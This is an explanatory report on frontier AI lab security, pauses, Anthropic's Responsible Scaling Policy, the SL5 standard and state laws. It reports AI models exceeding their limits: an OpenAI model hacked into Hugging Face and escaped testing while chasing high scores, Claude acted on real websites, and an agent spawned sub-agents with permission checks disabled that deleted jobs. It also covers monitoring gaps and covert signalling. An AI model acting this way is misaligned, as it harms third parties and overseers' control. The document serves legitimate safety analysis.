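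A further disclosure followed on 9 October, when Anthropic said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company considered the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026), Anthropic also planned better monitoring and more frequent reports.

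Cutting tests off from the internet is a simpler remedy than OpenAI's, and it doesn't require anyone to stop training. But it makes the tests less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how a model will behave once customers connect it to the internet.

### An engineering failure or a reason to slow down

The main argument for calling the July break-in an engineering failure is that many ordinary precautions were missing. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, and found afterwards that its standard ChatGPT set-up could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. Many of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Willison (2026), a software developer, suspects that the main explanation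 for the incident is that the model was still in training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, saw models trying to get a high score, not pursuing a long-term plan.

On this view, the remedy is to fix the tests, monitor the models and improve their training. OpenAI has some evidence that this works. When it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the hardest tasks in a simulated environment, without the usual safeguards, the model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, whereas Astra never did. However, OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and the September escape happened after it published this result.

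Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argues that better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough if models keep improving. He says the fault lies in how developers train them, and nobody knows how to correct it. Later events give this argument some support. OpenAI's repair in early July lasted two days, and its much larger effort in August lasted a few weeks. Unlike an ordinary software fault, a capable model may find a way around a repair while trying to complete its task.

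Mowshowitz's argument is strongest against the idea that withholding a model from customers is enough, because the prototype did its damage without being for sale. A security condition therefore has to apply to training and testing as well as release, but it doesn't have to cover all AI development. If OpenAI had required working monitors and several layers of isolation before testing any model this good at hacking, it would probably have prevented most of what happened in July, and research on less dangerous models could have continued.

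A general slowdown becomes easier to justify if conditions of this kind keep failing, but two failures at one company, the second apparently much milder, are not enough to show that they will. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August halt as a model for the future, with developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of accepting a fixed delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary.

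Adler's criticism fits the evidence well. OpenAI chose what to stop, set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Outside investigators examined the July incident, but in what it has published about the halt, OpenAI doesn't say that any of them had to approve the restart.

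## Anthropic's promise to hold back models until security was adequate

OpenAI set the conditions for restarting its training only after its models had broken into another company. Anthropic had tried to settle such questions in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Under this voluntary policy, it would stop training or releasing more capable models if its protections fell behind. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times, and the February 2026 revision removed the unconditional promise to stop.

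### The 2023 rules

The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of protections in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASLs differ from RAND's security levels because they also include protections against misuse by customers, and the numbers on the two scales don't correspond.

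Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* addressed catastrophes that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in an archive of AI policy documents, describes one threshold from an early version. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to meet two ASL-3 standards, one against misuse and one against theft of the model's weights.

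Anthropic had committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarises the 2023 policy as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. The promise had to cover training because even an unreleased model can be stolen.

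Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly blank, because it didn't yet know what such capable models would require. It hoped the policy would force its own staff to build protections in time, that rivals would adopt similar rules, and that governments would have stepped in by the time the protections became too demanding for one company.

### Which thieves ASL-3 was meant to stop

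In October 2024 Anthropic specified which attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. They included activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, along with state hacking programmes, but only those that attack many targets with known techniques. The standard did not cover a state that built a new method of attack specifically for Anthropic.

Anthropic also published a plan for the controls it would use. Employees would lose standing access to the model weights and need a colleague's approval for temporary access. The company would plant fake weights to catch intruders and regularly search its offices for listening devices. Two years later, OpenAI found a listening device in a conference room.

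On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees whom a government had bribed or threatened into working for it. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, and all state-compromised insiders, regardless of skill.

Later that month, the company activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, as a precaution, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold but could no longer rule it out, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model had not needed these protections, but the company had begun preparing them because it expected a future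 model might.

Anthropic kept its promise, but the list of attackers it had to protect against was shorter than at the start of the month. It explained that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a reliable way around the safeguards, called a jailbreak, than because someone stole the weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly affected the risk.

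This reasoning holds if a thief keeps the model private. It is much weaker if an employee publishes the weights online, because anyone who downloads them has a model without safeguards, and Anthropic can't fix a published copy the way it can fix a jailbreak. It is also less reassuring than it sounds that few employees could do this, as Nevo's example of 50 trusted employees showed.

Critics also said the word "insider" was unclear. Cloud companies own many of the machines that run Claude, and if their staff count as insiders, the exclusion covers far more people than Anthropic's own employees. On a narrower reading, the standard still requires protection against a technician who has physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights.

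RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. That possibility is consistent with the ratings the Financial Times reported in December 2026.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The recommendations for all developers are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table gives the parts on security, using the thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 version.

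| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
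| Automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Complete ambitious security research projects; log all critical development work and use AI to check it | Security roughly at SL4, with controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

Anthropic's recommendations and its own commitments differ most for the most capable models. It recommends that a developer whose model can automate AI research have SL4 security, meaning it can resist standard state operations. Anthropic itself promises to research better security, but it could complete that research without becoming any harder to steal from. In April, Anthropic recorded that it had achieved its goal of launching these research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals.

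The recommended security level also depends on politics. If developers and governments joined a credible system of safety rules, which does not currently exist, they would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. A reliable agreement between the United States and China could therefore make SL4 unnecessary.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act, and the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

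Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It gave the example of SL5, which RAND had judged "currently not possible".

The example doesn't support the change very well, because Anthropic recommends only something like SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. SL4 is expensive and inconvenient, and a company might reasonably refuse to bear that cost alone, but that objection is commercial, not technical. Anthropic said it had also rejected defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, because this would defeat the purpose of the policy. An openly weaker promise is indeed better than one that sounds strong but has no substance.

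### The promises to delay that remain

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then delay development and release until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risks were contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

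In the other situation, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that its model is safe. Anthropic would then delay until its protections were at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic seems to expect. Anthropic could still choose to stop in that case. In April it added a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy didn't require it, and in the summer it paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. But it decided on that pause at the time, and no earlier promise required it.

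The February rewrite added some checks in place of the old promise. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), distinguishes the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create from the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparison with its rivals, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide.

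### Security in the August 2026 risk report

The second risk report, published on 14 August, covers Anthropic's models and activities up to 15 July. Its appendix on model weights describes the limits of the company's protection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with chains of new zero-days. Anthropic conceded that no frontier developer can stop these state attackers.

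Anthropic listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly identity checks for people with special access. It removed caveats about six of them from the public version and didn't say which six. Removing the caveats was sensible, because a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but without them outsiders can't judge how effective the controls are.

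Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become harder to prevent. The company keeps adding computers from different suppliers, some with better security than others, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. As Anthropic checks customers' identities more strictly and makes Claude harder to copy through distillation, rivals that want its abilities could also have more reason to steal the weights instead.

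The report also revealed a new internal model, Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic had no plans to release it but used it for its own work. Mowshowitz thought a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and objected that Anthropic was still protecting its weights only at ASL-3.

Nobody can say whether the old policy would have stopped Model 2, because Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4. Under the present policy, Anthropic's duty to delay when it is in the lead applies only to a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. On an internal test of diagnosing past research problems, Model 2 solved 62.8 per cent, up from 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace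 its researchers would score about 85 per cent.

The company was less sure than before that its models were below the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes its admission that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic had also changed the threshold's definition in July, five weeks before publishing the report. A model no longer counts as crossing the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic argued that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which is fair, and Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. Still, a company is badly placed to redefine a threshold when it is unsure whether its models have crossed it.

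Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, and nothing in it required the company to hold back Mythos Preview. Anthropic did so because of the model's hacking ability, and this was its most important decision of the year to withhold a model. The decision reflects well on the people who made it, but it is also a reason not to rely on the policy.

The report describes an incident that monitoring missed because Anthropic wasn't logging the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers holding very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes this was an accident, but it can't be certain without logs. It has since added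 controls that would probably have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

### The critics and the defence

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, welcomed the rewrite's recommendation of SL4 and of protection against insiders up to the chief executive. His main complaint, which he repeated in August, is that developers change their rules when the rules become inconvenient. An if-then commitment is useful because the company makes it before knowing what it will have to give up to keep it. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, but wants much stronger reasons for doing so when a decision is pending. He now takes these policies seriously but not literally, since he expects companies to ignore a threshold when crossing it seems harmless and to respond to a danger that their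 thresholds miss.

The most public criticism came on 18 November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

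The statement may have drawn a wide range of signatories because people who disagree about how fast AI should develop can still agree that a company has broken a promise. But the number of signatures is weak evidence about Anthropic's security, since few of the signatories can have inspected it and their accusation is mainly about the race to build self-improving AI. Anthropic's own August report is stronger evidence against the company on security than the statement is.

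Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It admitted in February that this situation had not yet arisen. OpenAI was the first to announce a pause that summer, and an AI analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it didn't pause as well.

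The argument is weaker for theft than for some other dangers. If every developer's model can help make a weapon, one company's restraint achieves little, because customers can use another company's model. But a thief who wants the best model has to steal it from the developer that has it. If Anthropic is six months ahead and only its weights are secure, a foreign government can steal nothing better than what Anthropic had six months ago. The further ahead a developer is, the more its own security achieves without anyone else's help, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably has the most capable models in the world.

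This is a good reason for Anthropic to promise SL4 security by a specific date, whatever its rivals do. It is harder to say whether Anthropic should also stop training until it reaches SL4, because a long pause would use up the lead that makes its security so valuable.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave themselves room to relax their security standards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with a "high" level of dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards, including security controls, before release, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development. This is closer to Anthropic's old promise than Anthropic's current policy is. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledges the change. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety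 Framework recommends security based on RAND's levels, from about SL2 for a model that greatly helps with weapons or hacking to about SL4 for one that can automate AI research. These recommendations are meant for the whole industry, and whether DeepMind follows them may depend on whether other developers do.

### When such a promise holds

Anthropic kept its promise about ASL-3 but abandoned the one about later levels. It had described ASL-3 in detail well before it needed it, so its staff could work towards it, and it later said it had put the protections in place at reasonable cost. It also treated an unclear test result as if Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. For ASL-4, it expected a much higher cost and had no finished list of protections, so nobody could have said what would count as breaking the promise.

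Acting on unclear test results becomes harder as models improve, because the protections they call for become more demanding. A company can reasonably install protections that take a few months of engineering without proof that they are necessary. But if the protections require new hardware and much slower research, the company has a strong reason to wait for proof, which its tests may never provide.

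Anthropic can also change the rules itself. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Five of the policy's nine versions appeared in less than five months of 2026. Most of the changes were minor and Anthropic published them all, but the people a rule constrains also decide whether to keep it. In 2024, for example, the company disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true. In the same revision it dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, on the grounds that those models weren't dangerous enough.

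It would help to require six months' notice before any weakening of the security rules takes effect. Under that requirement, Anthropic would have had to protect Opus 4 against the longer list of insiders or delay the model. The company could still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't do so right before the rule became a problem.

Even a precise and stable promise needs someone outside the company to check it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used some non-public material to review one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In August Anthropic raised its rating to low.

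Nobody has published a comparable review of how Anthropic protects its weights. The policy requires an outside review only when a model is "highly capable" and the public report omits information that an outside researcher would need. A reviewer who could read the six missing caveats could tell whether ASL-3 stops the criminals and corporate spies it is meant to stop. The Trust has been able to request a review since April, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

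## The SL5 standard: what protection against states would require

SL5 is the top security level in RAND's study of weight theft. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it gave SL5 as an example of security that one company might be unable to reach alone. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 possible. Its preliminary draft of March 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describes what a developer would have to build.

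About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and people from data-centre companies. The Task Force thanks OpenAI's head of security, a deputy head of security at Anthropic and Rob Joyce, the former NSA official, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse the whole document. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, and a developer would also need many ordinary controls.

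### The attackers and the goal

The Task Force assumes an attack of RAND's strongest class, OC5, with about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. It mainly considers a developer whose models can almost do AI research without people. It expects the value of such models to come more and more from speeding up the developer's own research, and less from serving customers. Rival states would then have a strong reason to steal them.

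States might also want to sabotage AI developers' work. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the Task Force with Philip Reiner, argued in a talk, *Security* (2025), that this danger would remain even if Chinese developers had caught up. If two countries are level when AI begins to accelerate its own development, a setback of weeks or months might decide which one leads from then on.

The Task Force wants developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of putting SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to adopt the standard today. Researchers can work normally in the meantime, but the option is expensive because the developer has to prepare special buildings and chips before it knows whether it will need them.

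### An isolated network with sealed enclaves

The design starts with an air gap, meaning the network used for research and training has no connection to the internet or the company's other systems. This blocks ordinary remote hacking. Cathedral's agents could still have read Anthropic's salaries, but would have had no route from there to the models. An air gap would also have made it much harder for OpenAI's models to reach Hugging Face, although the Task Force leaves measures aimed specifically at misbehaving models to a later version.

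Researchers would have no internet access at their desks, so they couldn't look up a paper, install new software or use another company's AI tools there. Any new data would have to stay in a separate staging area until software, and sometimes people, had checked it for material designed to corrupt a model.

A developer can reduce the disruption by preparing early. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security, proposes finding out which websites employees rely on and replacing them one at a time, for instance by downloading Wikipedia. Staff can then report problems with a replacement while they still have the original.

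Inside the isolated network, the weights sit in sealed areas called weight enclaves. Only programs that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so an intruder elsewhere on the network can't simply start a program there to copy the weights. The Task Force also bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher can't type a command there, look at the result and try another.

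This would most slow work that needs direct access to the weights, such as studying how a model arrives at its answers. A researcher who normally tries ten versions of a program in a day would need two working weeks if each version took a day to review. The Task Force limits the delay by letting researchers, and the models themselves, run less thoroughly checked code in confined environments outside the enclaves.

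### The cap on outgoing data, and training at several sites

Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave, as a last defence against a theft that nobody has noticed. The Task Force doesn't say how low the cap should be, and it acknowledges that the method works only if the model is much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave.

Researchers would therefore have to limit how much output they send out of the enclave. They could summarise results inside it, or delete a model's reasoning before sending out its answers. If they deleted the reasoning, monitors inside the enclave would need to check it first for signs of trouble. Researchers could also have the best model write only the plan for an experiment and use weaker models outside the enclave to carry it out.

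The cap causes a much bigger problem for training. The Task Force confines each enclave to one building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. When a developer trains a model at several sites, the chips at each site use their share of the data to calculate how every weight should change, and the sites combine their results before continuing. A full set of changes contains about one number per weight, so it is roughly as large as the model.

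A cap that made stealing the weights take 100 days would therefore make sending one full set of changes take 100 days too, and ordinary training combines results many thousands of times. Developers could compress the changes or combine them less often, but a thief can also compress the weights, so the cap would have to be even lower.

The alternative is to carry encrypted drives between sites. The Task Force gives an example, which it calls speculative, of a form of reinforcement learning in which sites use these drives to exchange updates once a day. It accepts that training across several sites may prove infeasible. A developer would then need all the chips for its largest training run in one building. That is a concern after the strikes on Gulf data centres, because one building is easier to bomb than several.

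Offices and less sensitive computers can still be in different cities. The links between them pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The Task Force isn't sure that even this would keep out a leading state.

### Chips that keep secrets from their own servers

An AI chip sits in a server whose main processor, the host, runs the operating system and sends the chip data. Without special protection, a hacker who controls the host can usually read the model's weights from the chip's memory. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the weights reach the chip encrypted. The chip blocks the host's access to its memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the results before restoring access.

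The chips must also encrypt the data they send one another, so that a technician who taps a cable can't read it. They need protection against physical tampering because the weights have to be readable while the chip calculates with them.

Chips on sale today fall short of this. According to the Task Force, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure part of the host's processor, and chip makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also combine operations that are harmless on their own into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, chips could check that operations run in an approved order, or a developer could allow only a few large programs that it has already verified. The second option would probably make researchers wait for a new verified program whenever they wanted to try an unusual calculation.

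The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted also gave this kind of hardware high priority, ranking confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Their support isn't wholly independent, since at least four people contributed to both documents.

### Buildings, staff and suppliers

The Task Force takes its building rules from those US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with soundproofing, radio shielding and normally no windows, to block eavesdropping and side-channel attacks. Interlocking doors stop anyone slipping in behind an authorised person.

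The racks that hold protected models get a second shield, which weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. One reason is that an advanced model might learn to send a hidden message by varying its hardware's emissions.

Researchers could reach the isolated network only from inside such rooms, where the Task Force allows no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. They couldn't work on it from home, or join a video call from the room. Developers could at least put the rooms in San Francisco. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to move the best engineers to a data centre in the desert, because none of them want to go.

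To guard against insiders, the Task Force sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed, as are their referees. Higher levels bring stricter monitoring and more obligations, such as reporting foreign contacts and travel. Sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval.

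Requiring employees to act in pairs makes insider theft much less likely. In Nevo's example, 50 employees are each 98 per cent trustworthy. If each could steal the weights alone, the chance that at least one would is about 64 per cent. If they can act only in 25 fixed pairs, a theft needs two dishonest people in the same pair, and the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.02²)^25, or about 1 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because an intelligence service that had recruited two employees would try to get them paired.

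The draft seems to require more vetting than intended. Researchers can use the network only from shielded rooms, where two authorised people must always be present. Only people at the highest vetting level, which the draft describes as custodians of the weights, may enter those rooms without an escort. Taken literally, these rules mean that every researcher would need either a custodian's clearance or a custodian with them all day. A developer with hundreds of researchers could hardly escort them all, and clearing them all to the top level would defeat the purpose of having one.

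A company also probably can't vet people well enough to stop a state, since it can't search government intelligence files. The Task Force lists this among its main open questions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) describes a legal obstacle in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must generally tell that person and let them request the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the US Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a suspected spy could read the findings.

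Hiring only Americans would be simpler, but it would shut out many leading researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Thiergart considers normal government clearances too slow for the industry, and expects that dividing staff into sealed groups as strictly as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much.

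The government could help without taking over. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence and intelligence agencies to offer willing companies help with vetting, along with joint security research that companies can't do alone. Agencies could keep the sensitive findings from vetting and give the developer only a recommendation. This would avoid part of the California problem, although the companies would have to trust a judgement they couldn't examine.

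The last part of the design covers suppliers. A spy who alters a chip in the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other defences. The Task Force therefore wants developers to test and X-ray critical components, keep lists of approved manufacturers and bind subcontractors to the same rules. These checks delay purchases and leave fewer suppliers to choose from, which is a problem for companies that are short of chips.

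The Task Force treats training data as another part of the supply chain that an attacker can tamper with, and admits that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. An air gap doesn't solve this, because the developer itself brings the data across the gap.

### Why the work has to start early

A developer can't add a security feature to a chip that already exists. It has to persuade the manufacturer to include the feature while engineers are still designing the chip, and then wait for them to finish. Data centres are only a little easier to change. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features have to be included from the start. Companies are building data centres at a record pace, so the choices they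 make now will limit their security options in 2028.

A developer that starts preparing only once the danger is obvious will be late if preparation takes longer than the time left before the danger arrives. The Task Force allowed itself between three and nearly five years from its founding. If preparation takes four years and the danger becomes obvious one year before it arrives, the developer will be three years late.

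Developers' forecasts suggest that the danger may arrive first. The draft cites OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor without people.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| AI builds its successor (Amodei) | January 2027 to January 2028 |
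| OpenAI has automated researchers | By 2028 |
| Developers have the option of SL5 (Task Force's goal) | 2028 or 2029 |
| SL5 is running, if a developer decides at once | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 |

If these dates and Amodei's forecast are right, a model that can replace AI researchers would exist for six months to three and a half years before SL5 could protect it. The Task Force also thinks automated AI research will probably come before SL5 unless something changes, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology.

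Both forecasts come from companies that raise money on the promise of rapid progress. In August, Anthropic's best internal model still scored well below what the company expects of a model that could replace its researchers, so January 2027 looks early. But the security dates could slip too. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The ratings the Financial Times reported in December 2026 were much the same. Neither assessment is exact, but together they suggest that developers moved little up RAND's scale in a year and a half, and they would have to move much faster to reach SL5 by 2029.

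Some of the preparation has begun. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. The US government's standard is at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a first draft for the standards agency NIST, covers only the computers. It leaves buildings, staff and suppliers, which are among the things that take longest, to separate work.

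The lead-time argument for early investment is strong. It assumes only that a later model might be dangerous and that the preparations take years, so even people who don't think today's models are dangerous can accept it. Nevo makes a similar case in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He wants the United States to have the tools ready, and points out that having them ready doesn't in itself slow AI down.

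Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. IAPS reports that American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres. If the figures were $30 billion and $300 billion, the secure facilities would cost about as much as five weeks of that investment. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that can run a finished model but not train one. A developer could also move a model there if it turned out to be dangerous after training.

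Nevo doubts that companies will pay for this level of security on their own. A backdoor that a foreign state planted for use in wartime wouldn't reduce a company's profits in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't may fall behind them. He therefore wants the government to own the facilities and run them in partnership with companies.

The argument supports a slowdown only if developers become able to build an automated AI researcher before they can reach SL5. A developer that refused to build one without SL5 would then have to wait up to three and a half years, based on the dates above. Early investment in SL5 shortens that wait, so people who dislike the idea of a pause have a particular reason to support that investment.

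### Whether SL5 is attainable, and whether a developer could still serve customers

Several specialists doubt that anyone can reach SL5 soon. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, thinks it is currently impossible. IAPS points out that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, and the Task Force took many of its measures from governments. The Task Force would also let a company's own security chief certify the company's buildings, and asks whether such a certificate would mean much.

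Thiergart accepts that the job is very hard and thinks the industry started about three years late, but she expects strong security to at least make attacks far more expensive. The added expense would deter a state that was only mildly interested. It would do less to protect an automated AI researcher, because a state might spend a billion dollars attacking such a target.

Thiergart is more pessimistic about using these measures to contain an AI far more capable than people. She thinks no system could hold one indefinitely, and that containment would only provide time to find something better.

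The Task Force says it wants to keep innovation fast, but its draft doesn't estimate how much SL5 would slow research. That is the most important missing number, because a developer might switch SL5 on voluntarily if it expected to lose a tenth of its speed, but would probably delay if it expected to lose half. The mock data centres may be the best chance to get an estimate.

Serving the public is harder still, because customers can't reach a network with no outside connections. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving users at SL5 at all. The draft covers training and internal use, and a developer could go on selling weaker models from ordinary data centres. This would suit a company that earned most of its money from its own research, as the Task Force expects developers to do, but for now developers sell their models to hundreds of millions of people.

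It also means that SL5 protects a model only until the developer sells it. If an equally capable model goes on public sale six months later, a spy who can't get into the enclave can wait and try to steal that one from a less secure server. Six months of protection might still matter a great deal if the model is doing AI research, because the developer could use the time to build its successor.

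## What laws and government agreements require

No law requires AI developers to reach SL5. American law requires the largest developers to describe how they protect their model weights, but it doesn't make good protection a condition of training or releasing a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a security condition, but developers judge for themselves whether they have met it.

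| Rule | What it protects | Against whom | Who checks | Can weak security stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Unreleased model weights | "Internal or external parties" | State officials, without regular audits | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | The state's financial regulator and attorney general | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Broadly the same | Broadly the same | An outside auditor, yearly from 2028 | No |
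| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Models and the facilities that hold them | Non-state attackers, insiders and anyone else the developer expects | The EU's AI Office, using the developer's report | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Mainly other people, from what models do | Misbehaving models and people who misuse them | An auditor the developer hires | No |
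| Section 1513 of the 2026 US defence act | AI the Pentagon buys, including weights and research methods | The most capable attackers | The Pentagon | Only a sale to the Pentagon |

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53's main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they keep people inside and outside the company from altering or moving "unreleased model weights", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The phrase most naturally means weights that the developer has not published, so it would include the weights of a model that customers can pay to use but cannot download.

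The law sets no minimum strength for this protection. A developer could admit that it can't stop an attack by a state, as Anthropic did in August, and still comply.

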